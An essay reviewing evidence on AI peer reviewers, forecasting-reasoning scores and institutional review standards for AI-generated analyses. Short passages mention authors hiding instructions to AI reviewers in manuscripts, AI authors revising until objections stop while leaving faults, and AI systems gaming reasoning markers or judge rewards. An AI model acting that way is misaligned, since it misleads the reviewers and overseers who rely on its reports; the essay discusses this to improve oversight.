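AI models do far better on some versions of this test. Gomenyuk (2026), in the Russian-language *Large Language Models Outdid People at Finding Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies*, describes an experiment led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 models two sets of clinical papers containing the same 14 types of error. The first set had already been examined by 607 human reviewers. The second came from trials published in 2026, which the models were less likely to have memorized. The human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors. The models found between 53% and 99%, taking between 1 and 16 minutes per paper, and Claude Opus 5.5 found the most.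 Two other Anthropic models graded the answers, which might have favored Opus, although they used a fixed answer key.

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, reported much lower figures. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published in 2026 by journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and asked four models to review them. The models detected 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws.

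These two ranges barely overlap, and results also vary widely within each study. One of Hamroun's models scored more than three times as high as another on the same planted flaws. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the systems found between 30 and 71 of them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found about 84% of one class of errors in machine-learning papers, while two open-weight models tuned specifically to review such papers found under 3% of all the planted errors. A claim that "AI reviewers catch most errors" therefore means little without the name of the model.

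*Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) objects that researchers have mostly evaluated AI reviewers on how well they imitate human reviews. A model could become good at that without learning to find errors, since human reviewers miss most of them too. This may explain why those two specialized models found almost nothing. That is only a guess, but it is a good reason to ask how developers trained and tested a reviewer.

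The kind of error also matters. Together, the systems found 93 of Litvak's 100 errors. All seven that they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. As with the treatment plan that left out an MRI scan, there was nothing on the page for a reviewer to question.

Planted errors are also a simplification. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the errors in that test resemble the mix in real papers. Many tests plant one error per paper, while a careless analysis usually has several. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection got worse when a policy paper contained more than one error, so their best checker's 99% on single errors probably overstates its performance in ordinary use. They also found that the checkers' stated confidence was too poorly calibrated for deciding when to skip human review.

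### Alarms over nothing

A reviewer could reach a perfect detection rate by objecting to everything. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had AI models review hardware designs written as code. The models flagged between 96.5% and 100% of 114 faulty designs, but they also routinely rejected correct ones. GPT-5.4 flagged 110 of the faulty designs, but five of those flags were right only by luck, because the defect it reported didn't exist.

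Before planting any flaws, Hamroun had the same four models review the original articles. They recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%), with rates ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. These aren't strictly false-alarm rates, because a published article can still have serious faults. But the models can't all be right when they differ this much about the same 200 articles, and the verdicts of the model that objected to every article can't help a reader tell sound articles from flawed ones.

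Other models err in the opposite direction. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference that accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and o1, accepted nearly all of the papers. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted nearly two-thirds. Verma's prompts used the conference's own guidelines but didn't specify an acceptance rate, so each model applied its own threshold. A single "accept" from an AI reviewer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often that model accepts papers.

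### Whether AI reviews are better than human ones

Planted errors test whether reviewers find known faults. Another approach is to collect whole reviews and ask someone to judge them.

Kim and colleagues took 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose human reviews were public, and had three AI models review the same early manuscripts. The models could open the submitted code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. 45 scientists from the relevant subfields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how much it mattered on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

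| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were rated more significant. Only GPT-5.2's overall lead over the best human was statistically significant. The models' advantage depends on the significance rating, the least reliable measure, on which two scientists judging the same criticism agreed only 60% of the time. Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, so the lead is probably real.

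The AI reviews were also limited to five criticisms each, while human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues treat the limit as a handicap, but it could equally have helped, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out the weaker ones. In a later test of GPT-5.4, raising the limit to 15 did not lower the share of good criticisms, though an AI model graded them.

The scientists' comments explain many of the wrong criticisms. Most often, the models lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, but the expert replied that CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to release it. The models also reported material as missing when it was there. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-quality paper for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, although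 the paper gave an equation for that correction. The models did read the submitted code, which one expert admitted rarely doing because it takes so long.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reached the much stronger conclusion that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct. The AI reviews had about a third the rate of incorrect claims and no invented sources. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on draft papers, and 88% of authors who answered a survey rated their review's quality high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews blind, in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

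In the first comparison, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it also had the manuscript. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former journal editors each judged ten pairs and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

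The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference. A system built on GPT-5 wrote a clearly labeled review of each of 22,977 papers in under 24 hours. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues surveyed the participants afterward. According to Verma, respondents preferred the AI reviews especially for technical accuracy and suggestions for improvement. About one in seven committee members and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it hadn't.

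### Why the studies disagree

The choice of judge accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5.5 almost always preferred the AI review, and the editors preferred it 87% of the time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, who had just rated every criticism of the paper, thought GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human review 49% of the time. The AI advantage seems to shrink as judges know more about the paper. This comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues used older models and compared them with the best of several human reviewers.

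AI judges may be biased toward AI reviews. To test whether GPT-5.5 favored AI prose, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their lead. But a judge can also prioritize the same issues as a reviewer. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviews of the same paper and found that two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, while two humans did so in 3%. An AI judge may well rate an AI review as insightful because it raises the points the judge would have raised, and changing the style wouldn't remove that effect.

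The studies also measure the quality of reviews differently. King and Worthington counted incorrect claims, and the AI made fewer. Kim and colleagues asked whether the main point of each criticism was correct, and the AI did worse than the best human. A review can describe a paper accurately and still ask for something pointless. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's verdicts predicted which papers a leading finance journal later published. They helped, but only through the ratings of correctness and exposition, as the ratings of originality and significance added nothing.

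Models change quickly. King and Worthington cite a comparison of 119 papers at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a comparison of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Verma's four lenient models were all old by the time the results appeared. We can't infer much about the best current models from old failures, or about a cheap model that a busy office might use from the best model's success.

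### Heng Li's objections

The bioinformatician Heng Li thinks the enthusiasm is misplaced. Li (2026) objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that King and Worthington's AI judge probably works like the AI reviewer, and that the former editors hadn't read the papers closely enough to judge a review's scientific depth. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that the papers were almost all quantitative and that an AI model generated the criteria for comparing the reviews.

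These are good objections to the claim that AI reviews are better in every respect, but weaker objections to the claim that they are useful. Erz accepts that they are useful and has used AI models for friendly reviews for years.

Li puts more trust in authors, who know their papers best. In one study that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But authors at AAAI-26 preferred the AI reviews in more categories, so Li overstates the evidence in saying that AI review is generally not better "when you ask the authors or the reviewers." Authors also have a stake in the reviews, and Li concedes that they might favor whichever one requires less work from them.

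The AAAI-26 authors shared some of Li's complaints, ranking weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity as the AI reviews' worst faults. Unlike most journal authors, they didn't have to answer the AI review point by point. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points and imagines the despair of authors who must respond to each one. Li notes that no study has measured how AI reviews affect a normal review cycle.

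When an AI writes the analysis, it can answer 30 bullet points in minutes, but a person still has to decide which answers are adequate, and that person's time is now the scarce resource. Li also says that looking for planted errors has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where the reviewer mostly asks whether the work is deep and convincing. Finding serious errors is a much larger part of the job for someone deciding whether to act on a policy assessment, and Li agrees that AI is good at finding them.

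### Reviewers that authors can fool

Detection rates from planted errors don't measure how well a reviewer handles an author who is trying to deceive it. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports a test where AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the setup. It also cites work in which rewording a paper without changing its content shifted its scores. Authors can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in the manuscript. Being good at finding errors doesn't protect a reviewer from manipulation. Clanuwat's system scored well on planted contradictions and was still vulnerable.

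An AI author that can consult the reviewer as often as it likes can revise a report until the objections stop. Some of those revisions will fix the wording and leave the fault, even if the AI doesn't intend to hide it. Turner describes a proposal by King and Worthington that journals publish an official AI review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with the paper. Honest authors would catch many mistakes this way. The editor would then run a second AI review with a private prompt, which is a sensible precaution because authors can't revise their papers to satisfy it beforehand.

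### What a flag is worth

We need three numbers to interpret a reviewer's verdict: the share of analyses that are flawed, the *detection rate* (the share of flawed analyses the reviewer flags), and the *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound analyses they flag). Suppose 20% of 1,000 analyses are seriously flawed, and a reviewer has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
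|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Only 120 of the 360 flags, or one in three, are correct. If an expert needs an hour to check each flag, confirming each real flaw takes three hours on average. Of the 640 analyses that pass, 80 are still flawed, so the review lowers the risk of relying on a bad analysis from 20% to 12.5%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

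The false-alarm rate mainly affects how many flags are right, and the detection rate mainly affects how many passed analyses are flawed. Halving the false-alarm rate to 15% makes half of the flags right, but 10.5% of the passed analyses are still flawed. Raising the detection rate to 78% instead, which Luo and colleagues' checker reached with logs and code, lowers the flawed share of passed analyses to about 7%, but three in five flags are still wrong.

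The share of analyses that are flawed to begin with matters just as much. If only 5% are flawed, the original reviewer raises 315 flags and only 30 of them are right, fewer than one in ten. A reviewer that works well on an AI system that makes many errors may therefore raise mostly false alarms on one that makes few. Most of the studies of planted errors can't be used to estimate how bad this would be. Litvak, for example, didn't measure false alarms.

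At these rates, someone should take a closer look at a flagged analysis rather than reject it because of the flag. A pass should reassure the reader a little, and less if the reviewer saw only the finished report.

### Adding more reviewers

A second reviewer with the same error rates can help in one of two ways, depending on the rule for combining verdicts. The table assumes that the two reviewers err independently.

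| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right | Passed analyses still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 30% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Two reviewers, flag if either objects | 84% | 51% | 29% | 7.5% |
| Two reviewers, flag only if both object | 36% | 9% | 50% | 15% |

Flagging an analysis when either reviewer objects suits decisions where a missed flaw would be disastrous, such as whether to approve a dam. This rule also flags more than half of the sound analyses, so someone must have time to check the flagged ones. Flagging only when both reviewers object suits a screening stage where rejection is final and another good analysis is easy to get.

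If both reviewers always make the same mistakes, all three rows are identical and the second reviewer adds nothing. Copies of one AI model would come close to this. Different models do somewhat better. Litvak's systems found 93 errors together, while the best single system found 71. But combining reviewers' findings also combines their false alarms, which Litvak's figures don't include.

People add more variety. Kim and colleagues estimate that three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the items a human reviewer had criticized in a paper, but made only 46% of that reviewer's criticisms. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer hardly changed how much a panel's reviews overlapped. On a limited budget, the best panel is therefore probably one strong AI reviewer and one or two people from the field, rather than three AI models or three people. The people should spend their time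 on what the AI does badly, such as judging whether something important is missing and whether a complaint matters in that field.

A panel of experts only works if its members do their own reading. In a survey that Verma cites, more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. If three experts each paste a report into the same chatbot and lightly edit the response, the panel has in effect only one reviewer.

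### Independence from the author

A reviewer can make the same mistakes as the author or other reviewers, so an AI reviewer should at least come from a different developer than the AI author. Even then, the two may have the same biases. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found signs that AI reviewers give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose failures, risks or limitations, even when experts rate them as highly as other papers. A panel of such reviewers might underrate a sound report that a popular subsidy had failed.

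For human reviewers, independence can conflict with expertise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both results. They had studied the same questions, so better-informed reviewers would be hard to find, but they also had their own answers to defend.

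Two rejections are too few to estimate how often experts would reject AI research. By contrast, workshop reviewers gave one of The AI Scientist's papers an average score above the acceptance threshold. Those reviewers had less reason than the experts to favor a rival answer, but they probably also knew less about where such a project tends to go wrong. When the best-informed reviewer has a stake in the result, a reasonable compromise is to have that person list specific faults and let someone without a stake decide whether they are real.

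### Who answers for the decision

An AI reviewer can't lose its job or its reputation over a bad approval. Turner accepts that AI may already be better at helping authors improve a paper, but wants an accountable person to decide what a journal publishes. King and Worthington's results don't apply to that decision, because their reviewers advised authors and didn't choose between papers.

Naming a responsible person isn't enough if that person can deny how the review was done. Li points out that a reviewer suspected of submitting an AI's work can always claim to have used AI only to polish a draft. Confidentiality rules also give reviewers a reason to hide their use of AI. *AI in peer review*, a survey of publishing policies and research, notes that most publishers forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to AI tools. An office that commissions AI-generated analyses is better placed than a journal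 because it can supply an approved AI reviewer and keep a record of the reviewer's findings.

The person who signs should also know how often the office's reviewers are wrong. The office can measure this by occasionally slipping in analyses with a planted flaw and analyses that experts have thoroughly checked and found sound. With 50 of each, a measured detection rate of 60% would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points, which is rough but enough to distinguish a reviewer who finds most flaws from one who finds almost none.

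## Whether sounder reasoning predicts better results

Catching weak arguments is little help if they reach the right answer as often as strong ones. Good reasoning about an uncertain future improves the odds of being right but doesn't guarantee it, as a valid proof from true premises would. Measuring the improvement takes thousands of judgments with written reasons and known outcomes, and forecasting tournaments are one of the few sources of these.

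### Sixty patterns in 55,463 forecasts

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions, such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues studied the forecasters on the winning team. The researchers kept each person's first explanation on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 forecasts on 368 questions.

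They defined sixty reasoning patterns and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected deriving a base rate from past cases to go with better forecasts, and calling the outcome nearly certain to go with worse ones. GPT-4o read each question, probability and explanation, and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). They then used a regression to weight the patterns and give each forecast a single score. They fitted the weights on other questions, so a forecast's own outcome couldn't influence its score.

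Karvetski and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single forecast by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it, so that forecasters wouldn't look bad just because a question was hard. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging results over a season, including only people who had explained their forecasts on at least ten questions.

The correlation between the overall score and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. If score and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that an above-median score goes with above-median accuracy is

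1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. That gives 56% for single forecasts and 67% for forecasters, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Much of the difference is luck, which readers can't detect from a written explanation and which mostly evens out over many forecasts. Even if the result carries over to AI systems, a reviewer with one report from an unfamiliar system is in the situation the 56% figure describes. Someone who has scored many reports from each of several systems could rank the systems more reliably.

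A track record, if there is one, predicts accuracy better than the quality of an explanation does. Forecasters' accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, while the correlation between the scores of their current explanations and their accuracy reached 0.55.

### Which patterns mattered

Agreement between the probability and the explanation had the largest positive weight, for both forecasts and forecasters. For example, an explanation that describes a close call shouldn't end with a probability of 95%. More accurate forecasters also paid attention to how much time a question had left, while less accurate ones tended to oversimplify and ignore similar past cases. Sounding nearly certain was the worst sign for single forecasts.

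Of the 36 patterns clearly linked to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were linked in the predicted direction. One exception was complaining that a situation was too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy.

Half of these explanations had 35 words or fewer, making them much shorter than a policy report. Karvetski and colleagues had to drop ten patterns that appeared in under 1% of the explanations, including breaking a problem into parts, judging a source's reliability and testing how the answer changes with the assumptions. A reviewer of a long report would look for these things, but the tournament doesn't show whether they predict accuracy.

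GPT-4o saw the probability as well as the argument, so some of the score's predictive power may come from the probability. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong is penalized heavily, whatever the reasoning. Reviewers usually see the probability too, but a score based on the text alone would probably predict results less well.

### Better at finding bad forecasts than good ones

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The lowest group did worse than the small crowd by an average of 0.13 Brier points and the third-lowest by 0.04, an improvement of 0.09 within the bottom third of forecasts. The improvement was 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third. Forecasters' scores were also most informative at the bottom, though they still distinguished among forecasters higher up.

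A likely reason is that bad reasoning is often easier to spot in a written explanation than good judgment is. Anyone can see that an explanation contradicts its own forecast or rests on a gut feeling. But two competent explanations may both cite a base rate and a deadline, and the better forecast may be the one that uses the more suitable base rate. Recognizing which base rate is more suitable takes knowledge of the subject.

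A low score is therefore a good reason to look harder at an analysis, but scores are little help in choosing between two decent ones. Karvetski and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to improve a crowd's forecast by keeping only the individual forecasts with the best scores. This hardly improved the median forecast, which a few bad forecasts barely affect anyway.

### What human readers reward

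In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for how well they applied the guidelines taught in training. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with their own scores, then repeated the comparison on a separate study from 2025. The table shows how strongly each rating or score correlates with accuracy, and the chance that an above-median rating or score goes with above-median accuracy.

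| Data | Judged by | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated explanations, last season | Pattern score | 0.23 (57%) | 0.50 (67%) |
| Rated explanations, last season | Human ratings | 0.07 (52%) | 0.40 (63%) |
| 2025 study | Pattern score | 0.16 (55%) | 0.46 (65%) |
| 2025 study | Human ratings | 0.19 (56%) | 0.33 (61%) |

In the tournament, human ratings barely predicted whether a single forecast was accurate. The raters mostly favored the right features, such as facts and concrete detail, but weighted them wrongly. Length (measured as the square root of the word count) correlated at 0.62 with their ratings and −0.03 with accuracy. They also gave almost no weight to extreme certainty, the strongest warning sign in the same data.

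The comparison was unfair to the raters in one respect, because they saw the explanation without the probability and couldn't check whether the two matched.

The 2025 study had new forecasters and new questions, and the forecasters gave ranges of values instead of the chance of an event. Karvetski and colleagues applied the old tournament's weights, unchanged, to 42,809 new explanations. All the questions resolved after GPT-4o's training data ended, so its scores couldn't reflect knowledge of the outcomes, as they might have for the events of 2011 to 2015. The correlations fell only slightly, so knowledge of the outcomes can't explain most of the result.

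Human readers did slightly better than the pattern score on single forecasts this time, although length still best predicted their ratings. The pattern score kept its advantage in comparing forecasters, but its advantage in judging single forecasts depended on the data.

### Evidence and structure in AI forecasts

Those forecasters were all people. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions that had already resolved. The test set a simulated date halfway between each question's opening and its resolution, and a filter hid every article published after that date. Six models answered up to 120 questions each, and the researchers excluded any question that had opened before a model's training data ended.

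Some agents could search the articles, and some had to draw a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which led to others. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| No causal graph | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Causal graph | 56.6% | 64.4% |

Search raised accuracy by about ten points. Because Chi and colleagues controlled who could search, this is evidence that finding relevant information *causes* better forecasts, which the tournament correlations can't establish. The graphs made the reasoning more explicit but didn't improve the answers. They may have made the answers slightly worse, though a four-point gap on so few questions could be chance.

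Chi and colleagues also scored the reasoning. After each question resolved, an AI agent gathered evidence on how the outcome came about and built a reference graph. A forecast's source score was the share of its sources that appeared in the reference evidence. Its event score was the share of the reference graph's five most important events that also appeared in the forecast's graph.

For agents with search but no graph, the source score was nearly the same for correct forecasts (63.7%) and incorrect ones (61.5%). For agents with both search and a graph, the source score was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones, and the event score was 10.8% and 8.0%, respectively. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cited slightly better sources when it was wrong.

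A reviewer who has to decide early can't use any of these scores, because they all rely on hindsight. Some of the important events happened after the simulated date, so a forecaster could include them only by predicting them. Hindsight may also make the scores look more closely linked to accuracy than they are. For example, an agent explaining why a ferry line closed will look for articles about its troubles, so a forecaster who had cited reasons for optimism would get a low source score because the line closed. The reference graphs also contain errors. Human checkers accepted 68% of the 492 events they examined and found factual errors in 23%.

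Two other results suggest that judging an AI's reasoning gives some information about its answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* had an AI judge rate forecasting models on five aspects of their reasoning. Other models fell behind GPT-5 mainly in how they combined the evidence and in whether the prediction matched the reasoning, which was also the most heavily weighted pattern among people. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an AI judge's rubric scores on 100 model solutions had a modest correlation with whether the answer was correct (0.28 for one part of the rubric).

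### Rewarding people for good process

A pattern of reasoning may predict accuracy among people who follow it by choice but stop predicting it when people are rewarded for following it. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people judge better when they must answer for how they decided or for the outcome. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the early research on when having to answer to others improves judgment, makes no difference or harms it.

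Laboratory experiments mostly favor judging people by their process over judging them by outcomes. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list several benefits, including better-calibrated probabilities and a more thorough search for information. But they point out that the participants in most of these experiments didn't know what their evaluators would count as a good process. People in that position prepare for any objection, which makes them think more broadly. If an organization publishes its standard, employees may instead conform by doing whatever looks acceptable.

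The forecasting tournament tested a published standard. In the tournament's last season, the winning team gave all its forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their explanations.

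The group accountable for accuracy did best. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2, its average forecast scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the group accountable for both accuracy and process and 0.33 for the group accountable for process alone. The gap between the accuracy and process groups grew over the season. The difference between the groups' individual forecasters was smaller and didn't appear on every measure of accuracy.

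Readers rated the process group's explanations more highly, largely because they were longer and used more of the recommended techniques. The process group's comments led readers to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group, but the changes were no more helpful.

This was one design of process accountability, and a different one might have worked better. The accuracy group also received a score whenever a question resolved, about three times a month, so it may have done better by learning from its mistakes. A system that writes ten-year forecasts would get those scores too late to learn from them.

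In every group, including those rewarded for process, people who reported using more of the recommended techniques forecast more accurately. But rewarding process produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy did. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally failed to improve judgment on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

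The ratings in this experiment appear to be the same ones that Karvetski and colleagues later compared with their pattern score. If so, many of the rated explanations came from people who were trying to earn high ratings. That could partly explain why the ratings predicted accuracy poorly in the tournament and better in 2025. The pattern score still predicted accuracy in the same sample, even though some patterns overlap with the guidelines those people were following. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody had shown them the list of sixty patterns or rewarded them for matching it.

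### When an AI system knows the markers

Suppose half of the ferry forecasts that reach a review office are sound. At first, 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones cite a base rate, so a forecast that cites one has a 75% chance of being sound. Then the developer adds "always cite a base rate" to the system's instructions. Now 95% of the sound forecasts and 90% of the unsound ones cite one, so a forecast that does has only a 51% chance of being sound. A forecast without a base rate has the same 33% chance of being sound as before, but hardly any forecasts lack one now.

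Something like this could happen without intent to deceive. A person who cites a base rate has usually looked for one, whereas an AI system can cite one as easily as it writes any other sentence. It can also choose a probability first and then write an explanation to match. That would satisfy the most heavily weighted pattern in the tournament without improving the forecast.

The markers may also detect little in AI-generated analyses. In the tournament, the pattern score worked best on the bottom third of explanations, where people guessed or contradicted themselves. A current model asked for a careful forecast will seldom write explanations that look this bad. If nearly all AI reports fall in the upper two-thirds, the tournament results suggest that the score would barely distinguish the accurate ones.

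Training could make matters worse if developers use a judge's opinion of the reasoning as a reward, as happened with the chess models that learned to sound careful. Even without such training, model judges tend to be swayed by appearances. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that they give too much credit to clean structure and helpful comments in code, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs.

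Karvetski and colleagues report one experiment related to this problem. The tournament had randomly assigned some newcomers to training in probability, which covered base rates and common biases. The 214 trained newcomers scored higher than the 199 untrained ones on five patterns, including statistical reasoning and reliance on facts, but their forecasts were almost equally accurate. Earlier analyses of the tournament had found that training helped, so this sample may have been too small to show a benefit. The five patterns had almost no weight in the overall score, so the experiment shows that people can display more textbook reasoning without forecasting better, but not that they can inflate the overall score.

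The pattern score has therefore passed tests with new people, new questions and a different scoring model (Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correlations of 0.15 and 0.54). Karvetski and colleagues did not apply it to explanations written by AI, or to writers who knew the list and wanted a high score, and a reviewer of AI-generated analyses will face both.

The missing experiment would be simple. An AI system would forecast a set of unresolved questions twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with the sixty patterns and a request to score well on them. Researchers would score both sets of explanations, wait for the questions to resolve, and compare how strongly the scores correlate with accuracy in each set. Detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.19 to 0.05 would take roughly 780 independent forecasts per set of instructions. Scoring them would cost very little, since Karvetski and colleagues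 paid less than a cent per explanation.

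## A review standard for AI-generated analyses

Each check described so far misses many faults, so a reviewer needs to use several, in a sensible order, with a rule for what to do when an analysis fails one. Auditors, intelligence agencies, banks, governments and courts often can't wait for outcomes either, so they already have written standards for judging analyses early.

### Audits of accounting estimates

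A bank has to include expected loan losses in this year's accounts, although some of the loans run for decades. An auditor then has to accept or challenge the figure. In the United States, the auditor follows *AS 2501*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard that covers amounts that depend on subjective assumptions and cannot be measured exactly.

The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (2025) describes how auditors test an estimate. They can examine the company's method, data and assumptions, including whether the important assumptions fit other relevant information. They can also work out their own figure and compare it with management's. The document warns that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it. A reviewer of an AI-written forecast faces the same risk, and can reduce it by making a rough estimate before reading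 the report.

Auditors in many other countries use an international standard, ISA 540. The Center for Audit Quality (2017) commented on a draft revision and listed what auditors should understand about an estimate, including the method or model, the data, the assumptions, the relevant controls and whether management had hired a specialist.

Both standards still apply. The revised ISA 540 took effect for accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. AS 2501 took effect for fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020, and replaced three older standards, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Auditing Accounting Estimates in the COVID 19 Environment* (2020). PCAOB staff still rank estimates among the riskiest parts of an audit. This ranking reflects how hard the work is and doesn't measure how many bad estimates auditors catch.

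### Intelligence assessments

US intelligence agencies must follow *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and separate information from assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, they must explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They must also consider alternative explanations, name signs that would change their judgment, and explain any change from earlier assessments.

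The directive also makes later scoring possible. It tells analysts to make difficult judgments even if they might be wrong, and to state likelihood and timing clearly enough for someone to check their accuracy. It assigns a range to each of seven levels of probability, so "likely" means 55% to 80%. A range is better than no definition, but it is still too loose for a Brier score, because if the event happens, a forecast of 55% scores 0.20 and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04.

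The standards date from 2007, and the director reapproved them in 2015 and June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. ICD 203 was still on the official list of directives in 2026. Each agency must evaluate its own products against the standards and report the results every year. These evaluations can show whether analysts follow the standards, but an assessment that meets them can still be wrong.

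Analysts may not even follow the directive consistently. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used its probability framework. This is one person's experience of one part of the directive, but it suggests that people may not follow standards they find cumbersome.

### Bank models

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as predicting which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) in April, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance divides the review of a model into three parts: checking that its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with real results, and monitoring it as conditions change.

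Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank must use a model before validating it, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether several models share data or assumptions, since one error could then affect them all. The same risk arises when copies of one AI system review one another's work.

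The most useful idea in the guidance is "effective challenge," which requires critics to have expertise, independence, and enough standing to get something changed. An AI reviewer may find a serious error, but finding it changes nothing unless somebody has to respond.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for not following it. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't cover a loan forecast written by a language model. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems.

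### UK government analysis

*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is the UK government's guide to checking analysis of every kind. It assigns four roles. A commissioner asks the question, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it, and an approver decides whether the checking was adequate. One person can fill several roles on a small project, but nobody can be both analyst and assurer.

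The analyst records the question and its limits in one document and the planned method in another, and the commissioner signs both. The analyst keeps a log of assumptions, with the effect and reliability of each and the name of the person who approved it. The assurer then checks whether the analysis follows its design (verification) and whether it suits the decision (validation). For example, a ferry study that used a register of licenses instead of a record of sailings could pass verification but fail validation.

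For AI and other models whose workings people can't inspect, the guide puts more weight on the design and on expert checks of the outputs. An analysis may also have a "sunset date", after which nobody should use it.

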